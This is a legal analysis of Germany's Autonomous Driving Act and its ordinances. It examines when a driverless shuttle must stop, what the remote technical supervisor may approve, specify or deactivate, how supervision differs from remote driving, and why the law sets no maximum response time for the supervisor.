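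Neither Section 1e nor the bill's explanation of it specifies how long an interruption must last before the vehicle has to stop. On a literal reading, half a second would be enough. A vehicle built that way would stop often, and every stop in traffic carries some risk. Tolerating short gaps is more sensible as long as the vehicle is driving normally, because it does not need the supervisor for that. During a gap, however, the supervisor cannot deactivate the vehicle, which the Act requires to be possible "at any time". A manufacturer that wants to allow for gaps would therefore have to show the KBA why such a short loss does not matter.

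After losing its link, the shuttle can still follow the lane to a stopping place because its sensors, software and steering all still work. A remotely driven vehicle with no driving function of its own might only be able to brake in a straight line. On a bend with a radius of 200 meters, a gentle stop from 50 km/h would take it about 4 meters off its path, more than the width of a typical lane. A hard stop would keep the error to about 20 centimeters, but with the drawbacks for passengers and following traffic described above. Straight-line braking is therefore tolerable only at low speeds, on straight roads or with hard braking.

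In the Bundestag document, the Bundesrat raised concerns about places without reception, such as tunnels, and called for clearer requirements for operating areas. It also asked what would happen if communications with the supervisor failed completely, and whether supervisors could cope with many emergencies at once, for instance in a storm or a mass pile-up. The government declined to add more detail to the Act and referred to the ordinance it was preparing.

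The ordinance deals with dead spots mainly by requiring the keeper to prove that supervision is possible in the area at all times. A tunnel with no reception is a permanent, predictable gap, so an area that includes one should fail this test unless the keeper or a network operator installs equipment there. A temporary failure is harder to plan for. Two networks may fail together if they share a mast, a cable or a power supply. A shuttle in a tunnel during such a failure should drive out if it can. If it stops inside, the supervisor cannot speak to the passengers or prompt the shuttle to leave.

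In a regional outage, every driverless vehicle in the region would be right to stop, but dozens stopping within the same minute could block streets that the fire service needs. The Act regulates vehicles individually and has no rule for this. A keeper with a large fleet could still prepare, for example by having its vehicles look for stopping places away from junctions and main emergency routes.

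The vehicle must also stop if somebody gains unauthorized access to the link, because the instructions it receives are no longer reliable. A manufacturer that discovers such access must inform the KBA and the road authority without delay. Under the German model, an intruder with access only to the supervisor's channel could stop the shuttle or specify a maneuver but could not steer it, and the shuttle would still have to check the maneuver for danger. An intruder who reached the driving software itself could bypass that check. A drawback of requiring the vehicle to stop is that anyone who can jam the signal can make it stop.

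### Stopping or asking for help

The system limit is the least clear trigger. Suppose the shuttle approaches roadworks where the temporary lane markings have partly worn away, and its software cannot work out which way to go. The rule on system limits requires it to stop because it has reached the limit of what it can do. But Section 1e(3) also covers "other impairments" that prevent the equipment from managing the driving task alone. In these cases the vehicle need only ask the supervisor, with a sufficient time reserve, to specify a maneuver and then carry it out itself.

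Brettin and colleagues (2026) criticize the law for not clearly distinguishing between being unable to manage the driving task and reaching a system limit. "System limit" can also describe the moment when the vehicle needs help, so the law leaves unclear whether the vehicle must stop or may request help.

The vehicle probably must stop first. Section 1e(3) loosens only the first four requirements on the Act's list, and the duty to stop at a system limit is the seventh. The government also wrote in the Bundestag bill that the vehicle would "presumably" already be standing safely when such an impairment arose. Its example of a traffic light stuck on red fits, since the vehicle is already waiting at the light.

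The time reserve requirement suggests that the vehicle may also send a request while it is moving, since a vehicle already standing in a safe place has little need to give advance notice. The word "presumably" also allows for this reading.

The two rules fit together best if the duty to stop begins when the vehicle reaches the limit. A shuttle that detects the worn markings from 100 meters away could ask for help as it approaches, and would have to stop before the roadworks if no answer came. At 30 km/h, the supervisor would have about ten seconds to answer before the shuttle had to begin a gentle stop. If the shuttle noticed the problem only on arrival, it would have to stop before asking for help.

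This reading still leaves much to the manufacturer. Because the Act does not define system limits, one company could treat confusing markings as a limit and another as a routine reason to request help. Two shuttles might then lawfully behave differently at the same roadworks. The KBA could reduce such differences when it examines the vehicles' functions, but it has no statutory definition to apply.

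Brettin and colleagues propose limiting remote operation to places where a minimal risk maneuver is possible. The ambiguity about whether the shuttle stops or requests help first would then be less dangerous, because an unanswered request would end with the vehicle in a suitable place either way. The Act already assumes that the vehicle can always stop, but the stopping place that is "as safe as possible" may still be the only lane through a construction site.

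A road authority could adopt much of the proposal without a change in the law. The ordinance does not expressly require the authority to check an operating area for stopping places, but the authority could do so as part of its risk assessment and attach conditions to its approval.

A strict rule could, however, cut an operating area in two. A bridge without a shoulder may be the only link between a railway station and the district the shuttle is meant to serve. A milder rule would let the shuttle drive onto the bridge only if it had a working radio link and a clear road to the other side. Drivers already do something similar at level crossings, where they wait until there is room for their car beyond the tracks.

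## What the supervisor may decide

The technical supervisor can approve a maneuver the vehicle proposes, specify a different one, or deactivate the driving function. The vehicle does all the driving in each case, including the drive to a stopping place after a deactivation. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the official text of the Road Traffic Act, contains the wording in force.

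### Approving a proposed maneuver

If a vehicle can continue only by breaking traffic law, it first stops in the minimal risk condition. It then alerts the supervisor, proposes a maneuver, and sends the data needed to assess it. The vehicle moves on only if the supervisor approves.

The government's explanation in the Bundestag bill allows for "one or more" proposals. With a single proposal, the supervisor compares one maneuver with staying put. A shuttle stuck behind a van might also propose reversing to the last junction, and the supervisor would then have to decide which maneuver is safer. The Act has no rule for choosing between two acceptable proposals.

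The supervisor decides whether a maneuver is acceptable, but the vehicle has to choose the moment. Suppose passing the van means driving 30 meters in the oncoming lane at 15 km/h. This takes about seven seconds, in which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 100 meters. The shuttle should therefore pull out only if the oncoming lane is clear for at least 130 meters. A car that was out of sight when the supervisor looked at the screen could be too close a few seconds later, so an approval has to mean that the shuttle may pass once its own sensors find a large enough gap.

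### Specifying a different maneuver

The government wrote in the Bundestag bill that the supervisor should have the power to specify a maneuver "as far as possible". Section 1e(3), which covers situations that the vehicle cannot manage alone, has no such qualification. A manufacturer that relies on this provision must ensure that the supervisor can specify maneuvers.

The Act does not define how detailed the instruction may be. A supervisor might pick "pass on the left" from a menu or mark several points on a map for the vehicle to connect into a path. Both would fit the Act's wording as long as the vehicle still does the driving.

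The supervisor cannot override the vehicle when it rejects a specified maneuver as dangerous to people, even if the instruction is correct. Suppose a shuttle stops for a bundle of clothes that its software classifies as a person lying in the road. The supervisor can see what it is and specifies driving slowly over it. If the software still classifies the bundle as a person, the shuttle must reject the maneuver and stay where it is. The supervisor could then specify a path around the bundle, or the keeper could send somebody to remove it. The Act is right to accept this delay, because a system that avoided it by relying on the supervisor's judgment would also do so when the supervisor had mistaken a person for a bundle.

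The veto provision expressly covers only maneuvers that the supervisor specifies, not vehicle proposals that the supervisor merely approves. This gap is probably harmless, because the vehicle has presumably checked its own proposal before sending it, and its accident-avoidance system must keep working during the maneuver. For example, a shuttle with permission to pass the van must still brake for a child who steps out from behind it.

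There is also a gap in the supervisor's duties. Section 1f obliges the supervisor to deal with an alternative maneuver once the vehicle displays one. If the vehicle requests an instruction without proposing a maneuver, the supervisor has nothing to assess. The supervisor clearly may specify a maneuver in this situation, but the Act does not expressly require the supervisor to think of one. A supervisor who leaves the shuttle standing because they cannot think of a safe maneuver would therefore seem to comply with this provision.

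### Deactivating the driving function

The supervisor can deactivate the driving function at any time, but is required to do so only when the vehicle signals that deactivation is necessary. The supervisor must then act without delay.

It is unclear why a vehicle would send this signal, since a vehicle that recognizes a fault or reaches a system limit has to stop by itself anyway and should rarely need a person to stop it. The signal may be useful as a backup, for instance when two self-checks give conflicting results.

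Deactivation matters more when the vehicle has not detected a problem. A shuttle might repeatedly pass cyclists too closely while its software registers a normal trip. Since the supervisor does not have to watch, the first warning may be a call from a passenger, the police or a cyclist. The supervisor could then stop the shuttle at once. Section 1f does not expressly require this, because each of the supervisor's duties there arises only after the vehicle does something, but general duties of care would presumably apply.

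Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, write that the supervisor's role "resembles a remote control function with a kill switch function". The kill switch comparison is useful, but a kill switch normally cuts a machine off immediately, whereas deactivation under the Act makes the vehicle drive itself to a safe stop. The vehicle needs sensors and software to do this, and those may be the parts that are malfunctioning. An immediate cut-off would remove that dependence, but it could leave a moving vehicle without steering.

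The table shows who can start, veto and carry out each action under the Act.

| Action | Who can start it | Who can veto it | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maneuver that the vehicle proposes | Vehicle | Supervisor, by refusing or not answering | Vehicle |
| Maneuver that the supervisor specifies | Supervisor | Vehicle, if it would endanger people | Vehicle |
| Deactivation | Supervisor or passenger | Nobody | Vehicle, by driving to a stop |
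| Minimal risk maneuver after another trigger | Vehicle | Nobody | Vehicle |

The supervisor and the vehicle must both accept a maneuver before the trip can continue, but either can stop the vehicle alone. The supervisor cannot order the vehicle to ignore a stop trigger and keep driving. If a shuttle stops in an awkward place, the supervisor can only help it move on afterwards.

### The government's three examples

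The government's first example is an obstacle on a road with one lane in each direction, like the van in front of the shuttle. The Bundestag bill mentions a ban on overtaking as an alternative to the solid line. This raises the question of whether approval makes an illegal maneuver legal. Section 1e refers to cases where the vehicle can continue "only" by violating traffic law. The government's explanation is softer, describing maneuvers that would break rules "in the abstract" but that the supervisor approves as permissible in the particular situation, such as driving around a crashed car on the oncoming side. This suggests that the supervisor makes the judgment a driver would otherwise make, rather than granting an exemption as an authority could. If no driver could have justified the maneuver, the supervisor's approval presumably does not justify it either.

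At a traffic light stuck on red, the vehicle first has to distinguish the fault from an ordinary wait. Driving through a red light would break the law, but the vehicle should not switch on its hazard lights and call for help at every one. The supervisor must then judge whether the light has really failed. Several minutes of red would be good evidence, as would confirmation from the city's traffic control center, if the supervisor can reach it.

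Even when the light is clearly broken, drivers on the other road may still have green and will not expect a shuttle to cross. The supervisor should therefore approve the crossing only if the shuttle can detect traffic far enough away in both directions to let everyone else go first. If a parked truck hides the cross traffic, the supervisor should refuse.

The third example is the slow drive from the hard shoulder to a lay-by. The vehicle is already in the minimal risk condition, so it does not have to move to reach that condition, but the drive lets the passengers get out away from fast traffic.

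After every stop in the minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the occupants without delay, and may learn something important that the vehicle has not detected. A passenger might feel ill or be unable to climb over a crash barrier. The supervisor has to weigh such needs against the danger of driving slowly along the motorway to a lay-by. A drive of 200 meters may well be worth the risk, but if the nearest lay-by is three kilometers away, it may be safer to wait for a recovery vehicle. A fault in the vehicle may also rule out the drive.

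### A duty to assess

The supervisor must assess a maneuver as well as release the vehicle for it. The government's draft of Section 1f(2) no. 1 required only the release (freischalten, literally to unlock or enable). The transport committee rewrote the provision to add the duty to assess, as its Bundestag report shows.

| | Draft | Enacted Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor must do | Release the vehicle for the maneuver | Assess the maneuver and release the vehicle for it |
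| Display | The vehicle displays a maneuver | The vehicle displays a maneuver |
| Data | The data allow an assessment of the situation | The data allow the supervisor to assess the situation |
| Safety | No condition | The maneuver does not endanger road safety |

Read literally, the draft required the supervisor to release a maneuver as soon as the data were good enough to judge it, even if the supervisor judged that it would hurt somebody. The government can't have intended this. Its explanation in the Bundestag bill already described the supervisor as assessing proposals and approving them "where appropriate". The committee wrote this understanding into the Act, although it described the change only as making the supervisor's duties more specific.

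The small change in the data condition is also useful, because under the draft a manufacturer could have argued that the data were sufficient if an expert would have understood them. The enacted text refers to the supervisor's own ability to assess the situation, so a supervisor who finds the camera picture too dark to do so does not have to approve the maneuver.

The new sentence is still slightly awkward, because its conditions apply grammatically to both assessing and releasing. Read literally, it requires the supervisor to assess a maneuver only if it is already known to be safe, which nobody can know before assessing it. The sensible reading is that the supervisor must assess every displayed maneuver and release the vehicle if the other conditions are met.

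This reading also means that the supervisor must approve a maneuver that does not endanger road safety if the data are sufficient. The supervisor may not refuse just because they would prefer to wait for the police or dislike crossing solid lines. In practice, they still have plenty of room for caution, since they judge whether the data are sufficient and the maneuver is safe.

The supervisor must consider road safety as a whole, whereas the vehicle's veto depends only on danger to people. For example, a maneuver that would leave the shuttle stranded across a tram track might pass the vehicle's check because nobody is in danger at that moment. The supervisor should still refuse it because a tram may be coming.

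### Why this is not remote driving

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) classifies the technical supervisor as a remote assistant. Researchers from German research institutes, universities and companies, including the Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, wrote the paper to give lawyers, engineers and psychologists a common vocabulary.

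One classification divides the work of a driving system into three stages. In the "Sense" stage, the system detects and interprets its surroundings. In the "Plan" stage, it chooses an action, path and speed. In the "Act" stage, it controls the steering, throttle and brakes. If the vehicle uses a remote person's input only for sensing or planning, the person is giving remote assistance. If the input goes directly to the controls, the person is driving.

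This test does not depend on the operator's equipment. Shi and colleagues describe a vehicle that cannot tell whether an object ahead is a real obstacle or only a shadow. A remote operator could turn a steering wheel to show whether to drive around the object or over it. This would still be remote assistance if the vehicle used the movement only as information and did its own steering. A mouse, however, could be a tool for remote driving if its movements controlled the steering directly.

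Under German law, the supervisor's input has to enter before the "Act" stage, because the vehicle must still be able to check the maneuver. The classification is therefore convincing for approved and specified maneuvers. Shi and colleagues also call the supervisor's assistance "reactive", meaning that it answers a request from the vehicle. This is less accurate for deactivation, which the supervisor may start without a request. Their own definition of remote assistance also includes a "proactive" form, with deactivation because of a vehicle defect as an example. Another taxonomy they review puts releasing, stopping or deactivating a vehicle in a separate category, remote intervention. Under that taxonomy, much of the German supervisor's job would be intervention rather than assistance, but none of it would be driving.

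Kriebitz and colleagues compare technical supervision to "remote control", which is misleading if readers imagine somebody steering the vehicle. They also mention that the vehicle must be able to counteract a dangerous instruction from the supervisor, which a remote-controlled car normally can't do.

### The remote driving ordinance

Germany regulates remote driving in its Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). The ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of 30 November 2030. The law firm CMS, in its article *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, describes it as a framework for trials with demanding requirements.

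The remote driver is legally the driver while they control the vehicle or are required to control it. The driver must be at least 21, have held a suitable licence for at least three continuous years, and work for the keeper under an employment contract. The keeper must also train the driver for the particular vehicle. The driver may drive only one vehicle at a time, must observe the limits on driving hours and may not carry dangerous goods. The driver and the equipment must both be in Germany.

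A remotely driven vehicle needs a permit from the KBA, an approved operating area and registration, much like a driverless vehicle. The keeper applies for the KBA permit, whereas for a driverless vehicle the manufacturer applies. The keeper must also commission independent research into the effects on traffic and on the remote driver, and submit a final report 36 months after registration.

The ordinance defines transmission delay as the time a camera image takes to reach the driver's screen plus the time a control command takes to reach the vehicle. If the delay exceeds 0.2 seconds, the driver must slow down so that the vehicle travels no farther during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds at its current speed. For a current speed v and a measured delay of t seconds, the new speed limit is v × 0.2/t. For example, a vehicle traveling at 50 km/h covers 2.8 meters in 0.2 seconds. If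 the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 km/h.

A technical supervisor does not need such a rule for steering, because the vehicle controls itself while the message travels. An extra tenth of a second matters little when a stationary shuttle is waiting for permission to pass a van, since the supervisor will usually take far longer than that to decide.

The ordinance on remote-controlled cars does not turn technical supervisors into remote drivers, because it expressly leaves Sections 1a to 1k of the Road Traffic Act unaffected. The two roles are easy to confuse, and heise online's *Federal government creates legal basis for the use of remote-controlled cars* introduces the ordinance as concerning "teleoperation by technical supervisors".

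A company might still want to combine the roles by having a supervisor drive the shuttle remotely whenever a maneuver is too difficult for it. The vehicle would then need to satisfy both sets of rules, which could be harder for a purpose-built shuttle than for a converted production van. The remote driving ordinance requires the underlying vehicle to have an EU type approval or a permit under Germany's ordinary vehicle regulations. It does not list the special operating permit for driverless vehicles as an alternative.

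Staffing could be another obstacle. In its report, the Bundestag's transport committee expected keepers to hire commercial providers for technical supervision. But a provider's employee could not step in as a remote driver, because the ordinance requires the keeper to employ the remote driver.

### How much control approval gives

A supervisor who approves a vehicle's proposed maneuver can have little control, because the vehicle determines when to contact the supervisor, which maneuvers to propose and what information to send. The supervisor has not been watching the trip and must judge from what the vehicle sends. If the shuttle's software has missed a cyclist beyond the van, its proposed maneuver will not allow for the cyclist, and a display that shows only the objects the software has detected will not reveal the mistake.

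Shi and colleagues show that information can change at several points on its way to the supervisor. Software in the vehicle may join camera views together and must encode the data for transmission. Software in the control center decodes the data and may modify them again before displaying them. Much of this processing is necessary to make the picture usable. The Act requires only data for judging the situation and does not specify that the supervisor must see an unprocessed camera image.

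Routine can weaken control further, because a supervisor who has seen 99 safe proposals in a row may not look carefully at the next one. The supervisor also has an incentive to approve, since refusing leaves passengers stranded and approving frees the supervisor to turn to the next vehicle. Kriebitz and colleagues do not make this objection, but they recommend using experiments to identify people's biases and designing human-machine interfaces accordingly, although they consider this particularly relevant to Level 3.

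The most persuasive reply is that the vehicle needs approval to continue but not to stop. A confused or badly informed supervisor can refuse, and the vehicle will stay in the minimal risk condition. The data condition in Section 1f supports this, since a supervisor who cannot assess the situation has no duty to approve anything. This is better than letting the vehicle go ahead unless somebody objects in time.

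Passengers can also tell the supervisor what they see through the window, and the supervisor can specify a maneuver that the vehicle did not offer. Both help less with an empty delivery vehicle, whose cameras may provide the only view of the scene.

One might also argue that the supervisor has little control but doesn't need more, because the vehicle is responsible for avoiding collisions. This argument works well in the case of the van. The shuttle can drive in the oncoming lane and stopped only because a traffic rule barred it from that lane. The supervisor's decision doesn't affect its ability to detect other vehicles.

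The argument is weaker when the vehicle requests help because it cannot interpret its sensor data. Shi and colleagues point out that if a remote assistant marks an area as drivable after the vehicle has detected an object there, the vehicle may ignore the object and its collision avoidance may no longer be reliable. They therefore consider continuous monitoring mandatory when a remote assistant directs a vehicle outside the conditions it was designed for. Within those conditions, the assistant may approve the maneuver and stop monitoring.

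The Road Traffic Act does not make this distinction. It does not expressly require the supervisor to watch a maneuver after approving it, whatever the reason for the request. A keeper could easily add this duty to its own procedures. If a shuttle requested approval to pass a confusing object, the supervisor would keep the camera picture open until the shuttle had passed, ready to deactivate the driving function. This would take up time that other vehicles might need, but only in difficult cases. It would work only at low speed, because a person watching a delayed picture cannot stop a fast vehicle in time.

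The records required by section 1g may not show how often supervisors refuse proposals. The keeper must store the number and times of approvals, as well as commands sent to the vehicle from outside, but the section does not list refusals separately. A refusal sent as a command should appear in the records, but a supervisor who leaves a request unanswered sends nothing. The approval figures alone therefore cannot show what share of proposals supervisors accept.

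The records are more helpful after an accident. The committee gave injured parties a right to information from the keeper, and its Bundestag report mentions that they could find out whether the supervisor had approved an alternative maneuver. This would show that someone approved the maneuver, but not how carefully that person had looked. A keeper could test that by including unsafe proposals in simulator exercises and counting how many its supervisors approved.

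## How long the supervisor may take to answer

German law sets no maximum response time for the technical supervisor. The Road Traffic Act and the 2022 ordinance refer to time in several places, but never set a limit in seconds or minutes for the supervisor's answer. The drafters could leave this open because they expected the vehicle to be stopped somewhere safe while it waited.

### The time words

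The table lists the expressions that affect the supervisor's work. They come from the Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, and from the ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr.

| Expression | Provision | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "With a sufficient time reserve" (mit ausreichender Zeitreserve) | Act, Section 1e(2) no. 9 and 1e(3) no. 3 | The vehicle announces that it needs the supervisor |
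| "Without delay" (unverzüglich) | Act, Section 1e(2) no. 6 | The vehicle reports an impairment |
| "As soon as" (sobald) | Act, Section 1f(2) no. 1 | The supervisor assesses a maneuver and releases the vehicle for it |
| "Without delay" | Act, Section 1f(2) no. 2 | The supervisor deactivates the driving function when the vehicle signals the need |
| No time word | Act, Section 1f(2) no. 3 | The supervisor evaluates signals about the vehicle's condition |
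| "Without delay" | Act, Section 1f(2) no. 4 | The supervisor contacts the occupants after a stop in the minimal risk condition |
| "At any time" (jederzeit) | Act, Section 1e(2) no. 8 | The supervisor and the passengers can deactivate the driving function |
| "At all times" (zu jeder Zeit) | Ordinance, Section 8 | The keeper proves that deactivation and approval are possible |

"At any time" concerns availability rather than speed, as does "at all times" in the keeper's proof.

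Section 121 of the German Civil Code defines "without delay" as "without culpable hesitation" (ohne schuldhaftes Zögern), a settled definition that lawyers use well beyond that section. The permissible time therefore depends on the person's conduct and circumstances. A supervisor who spends three minutes on an emergency call for one shuttle before speaking to the passengers of another has probably not hesitated culpably, but one who finishes a private phone call first probably has, even if it takes only one minute.

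Section 1f requires the supervisor to deal with a proposed maneuver "as soon as" the vehicle displays it, the data allow an assessment and the maneuver does not endanger road safety. This fixes when the duty begins, but not how long the assessment may take. Unlike the deactivation duty, it does not include the words "without delay". The difference makes sense, because a hasty decision to stop does less harm than a hasty decision to continue. However, the government's explanation in the Bundestag bill does not mention the difference, so it may be an accident of drafting.

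The duty's starting point can also cause trouble. The duty begins when the vehicle's system displays the maneuver to the supervisor. In a control center with a shared queue, a request might wait several minutes before it appears on anybody's screen. The supervisor has arguably done nothing wrong during that time. The keeper, who must ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks, would find the delay harder to defend.

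### How much reserve is sufficient

According to the Bundestag bill, the vehicle must signal what it needs early enough for the supervisor to fulfil the duties in Section 1f. A time reserve is therefore sufficient if it lets the supervisor notice the alert, understand the situation and act.

Whether a vehicle passes this test depends on supervisors whom the manufacturer may never meet. Twenty seconds might be enough for a supervisor whose only job is to look after one shuttle, but not for one who is already dealing with another vehicle. When the manufacturer applies for the operating permit, it must declare that its vehicle meets the requirement, even though the keeper has not yet applied for an operating area. The manufacturer therefore has to make an assumption about the control center, and the Act does not expressly require it to tell the keeper what it assumed.

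In the German text of Section 1e(2) no. 9, "with a sufficient time reserve" directly follows the word for deactivation, so a strict reader could apply it to deactivation alone. The bill's explanation places the phrase after the whole list, where it also covers the release of alternative maneuvers and signals about the vehicle's condition. Which reading is right has little practical effect, because a vehicle that proposes a maneuver because it would otherwise break traffic law has already had to stop. Section 1e(3) also separately requires a time reserve when the vehicle asks the supervisor to specify a maneuver.

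### The figures in the annexes

Annex 1 of the ordinance, from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, contains many figures in seconds, all about the vehicle's own driving. It sets a three-second margin for giving way and has detailed rules for when another car cuts in ahead. These rules apply if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it entered the lane. The vehicle then has 0.1 seconds to begin braking. If it carries standing or unbelted passengers, the annex adds an assumed 0.12 seconds for it to reach its full braking rate of 2.4 meters per second squared.

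Annex 2, on stored data, requires the vehicle to record the time of each approval in hours, minutes and seconds, but sets no limit on the supervisor's response time. Annex 3, on the manufacturer's documents, sets no limit either.

The drafters evidently did not consider a numerical time limit necessary for the supervisor's answer, although they set fixed intervals for other human tasks. The keeper must have the vehicle checked every day before service begins and fully examined every 90 days.

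### Why a standing vehicle can wait

In its reasoning for the Bundestag bill, the government left the vehicle to handle sudden disturbances and expected most requests for help to come when the vehicle was already standing safely. A supervisor who was ready but not watching could therefore take the time needed to answer.

The ordinance turned this expectation into a rule for designing the interface between the vehicle and the supervisor. According to Annex 1, a vehicle driving autonomously in its operating area needs to interact with the supervisor only in exceptional situations. In the annex's description of maneuver approval, the vehicle has already entered the minimal risk condition and leaves it with the supervisor's support. The Bundestag's transport committee had added a standstill to the definition of that condition, so a vehicle waiting for approval in this situation must be stationary.

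The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport gives a different order of events on its English-language page. The system first prompts the supervisor, and if nobody reacts, it puts the vehicle in a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping on a hard shoulder. The Act is not entirely clear about whether the vehicle must stop before asking, but under either reading the vehicle ends up stopped if the control center does not answer.

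A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the shuttle kept driving at speed v while it waited T seconds for an answer and then had to brake at a rate a. It would need a clear road of length

vT + v²/2a.

A shuttle braking from 50 km/h at 2.4 meters per second squared stops in 5.8 seconds and 40 meters. The ordinance's allowance for the brakes to respond adds about 2 meters, which the table leaves out. If the shuttle waited 30 seconds for an answer before braking, it would travel another 417 meters.

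| Time until the answer | Clear road needed at 30 km/h | Clear road needed at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 98 m | 179 m |
| 30 seconds | 264 m | 457 m |
| 4 minutes | 2.0 km | 3.4 km |

A shuttle in a city will rarely have this much warning. If it detects confusing roadworks from 100 meters away at 50 km/h, it can wait only 4.3 seconds before it has to brake. That is very little time for a supervisor who has not been watching the trip and must first find out where the shuttle is.

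If the shuttle brakes without waiting for the supervisor, it needs only a distance of v²/2a to stop. This distance does not depend on the supervisor's response time T, so the shuttle stops within the same 40 meters whether the answer comes after ten seconds, after ten minutes or not at all. The supervisor has no deadline because braking is the only urgent task, and the vehicle does it itself.

The time reserve is then mainly for comfort and traffic flow. If the supervisor answers within the 4.3 seconds, the shuttle may be able to continue without stopping. Otherwise, the passengers have to wait.

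A late answer could still be a problem if the situation has changed since the vehicle sent its data. The ordinance deals with most of this danger by requiring the vehicle to evaluate the current traffic before carrying out a maneuver. But the supervisor's judgment may still be out of date, for example if a police officer has since arrived and begun directing traffic around the van. The supervisor should look at a new image before approving, and a keeper could have its software discard requests whose data are too old.

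### The deadline for a Level 3 driver

The Act uses nearly the same words for a Level 3 car. There they create a real deadline, because the car keeps moving while the driver gets ready to take over. Drivers who look away from the traffic must therefore stay alert enough to notice the car's request.

For Level 3 systems, UN Regulation No. 157, as adopted in 2020, sets a minimum wait. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning its own minimum risk maneuver, except in a severe failure. The system has to keep driving in the meantime. At 60 km/h, the original speed limit for these systems, the car covers 167 meters in ten seconds. At 130 km/h, which Germany was seeking to allow when the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport wrote its page, it would cover 361 meters.

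Level 4 differs from Level 3 in what the law expects of the person. The ministry cites the ability to reach a minimal risk condition without human help as a difference, but this is too simple, because a Level 3 car under the UN regulation also slows down and stops if its driver does nothing. The Level 3 driver has a duty to take over, and the car's stop is a fallback for when the driver fails to do so. A technical supervisor has no duty to take over a moving vehicle, and the vehicle's stop is an ordinary part of the procedure. Once the vehicle has stopped, the ordinance requires the supervisor to take over the driving manually if a defect caused the stop.

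Drivers must also take control without a request if obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. For example, a driver who notices that the car is heading into a flooded road cannot wait for a warning tone. Neither Section 1f nor the rest of the Act expressly gives supervisors this duty, and a supervisor usually could not see the water.

| | Level 3 driver | Technical supervisor |
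|---|---|---|
| Where the person is | At the wheel | Usually in a control center |
| What the vehicle does during the wait | Keeps driving | Usually stands still |
| What the person must do when the vehicle asks | Take over the driving | Assess a maneuver or deactivate the driving function |
| Must act on obvious circumstances without a request | Yes | Not expressly |
| Figure in seconds | At least ten before the car's own stopping maneuver, under the 2020 UN rules | None |

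### What a slow answer costs

A late answer is therefore unlikely to cause a crash directly, but it can hold up traffic. Suppose the shuttle is waiting behind the van on a road that carries 600 vehicles an hour in its direction, and oncoming traffic prevents anyone from passing. In four minutes, 40 vehicles arrive behind it. If each takes up seven meters, the queue is 280 meters long and may reach back across the previous junction. After 20 minutes, 200 vehicles are waiting in a queue of 1.4 kilometers. The van causes the blockage at first, but once the oncoming lane clears, any further delay is due to the missing approval.

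Some drivers will try to pass both the shuttle and the van, which means driving further on the wrong side of the road. Others may not expect a stationary vehicle and brake late. A slow answer can therefore increase the risk of a crash even though the shuttle is not moving.

Passengers lose time and may become worried. The Act is stricter here: the supervisor must contact them without delay. According to the Bundestag bill, the supervisor should tell them what has happened and what they should or can do. A supervisor could comply by speaking to them within half a minute and then taking longer over the maneuver. Most passengers probably care more about getting a short explanation than about whether they wait two minutes or three.

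The delay is more serious for emergency services. If a shuttle without conventional controls is blocking a narrow street, the crew of a fire engine behind it may have to wait for the supervisor's prompt or find another route. If they wait, a four-minute queue at the control center adds four minutes to their journey.

The Act does provide an argument against such delays. The provision that requires the supervisor to contact the passengers also requires them to initiate the measures needed to secure traffic, and "without delay" can reasonably be read to cover both duties. According to the bill, these measures include making sure the vehicle does not obstruct traffic, placing an emergency call if necessary, and contacting other road users or the emergency services. If approving a safe maneuver is the quickest way to clear the lane, the supervisor may have to decide on it without delay, even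 though the duty to assess maneuvers does not include those words. The ordinance also has a separate rule on removing a vehicle that endangers traffic.

This still sets no maximum response time, and a supervisor busy with a more urgent case may not be at fault. It is also a legal argument to be made after the fire engine has been held up.

When a vehicle reaches the edge of its operating area and a human driver is to continue the trip, the ordinance requires the vehicle to prompt that person with steadily increasing intensity, for instance with louder tones or stronger vibrations. If the stationary vehicle would obstruct traffic, the prompt must warn of this. The ordinance has no such rule for unanswered requests to the remote supervisor, but a keeper could program its control center to move a shuttle up the list when it has waited a long time or is blocking the only lane.

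### Cases that cannot wait

The assumption of a safe standstill fails when the vehicle does not detect that it should stop, like the shuttle that passes cyclists too closely while registering a normal trip. Deactivation is then urgent, but the timing rules help little. They require the vehicle to announce the need for deactivation with a sufficient time reserve and the supervisor to respond without delay, yet a vehicle that wrongly registers its condition as normal sends no announcement.

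Most of the delay in stopping a shuttle would occur before the supervisor knew about the problem. Suppose a cyclist phones the operator to report a problem with a shuttle, and it takes two minutes to reach the supervisor and identify the right vehicle. At 30 km/h the shuttle travels a kilometer in that time. The supervisor might then need only two seconds to deactivate it, so a rule that every supervisor must react within ten seconds would barely shorten the delay.

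Passengers can deactivate the vehicle themselves, which is much faster. As soon as someone on board notices the danger and does so, the shuttle begins looking for a place to stop. This does not help when the shuttle is empty or the passengers are looking at their phones. In those cases, a telephone number and a large vehicle number on the outside would shorten the search. Software in the control center could also compare each shuttle's driving with the rest of the fleet and flag unusual behavior.

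The assumption also fails when the vehicle detects that it must stop but has no safe place to stop. A shuttle might stop across a tram track because a delivery truck is blocking the road ahead. If a tram runs every five minutes, the supervisor has at most five minutes to respond, and perhaps only a few seconds. The best first step may be to call the tram operator's control center, since stopping the tram removes the danger while the supervisor works out how to move the shuttle. The Act supports this through the duty to secure traffic, but the supervisor can fulfil that duty in time only if the alert makes clear that the shuttle is on a track.

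A medical emergency on board can be just as urgent, even if the shuttle has stopped in a safe place. A passenger who collapses needs an ambulance, and the supervisor may be the only person who knows the shuttle's exact position. The supervisor's duty to contact the occupants without delay applies only if the shuttle has entered the minimal risk condition. If it is still driving normally, somebody on board must call for help or deactivate it.

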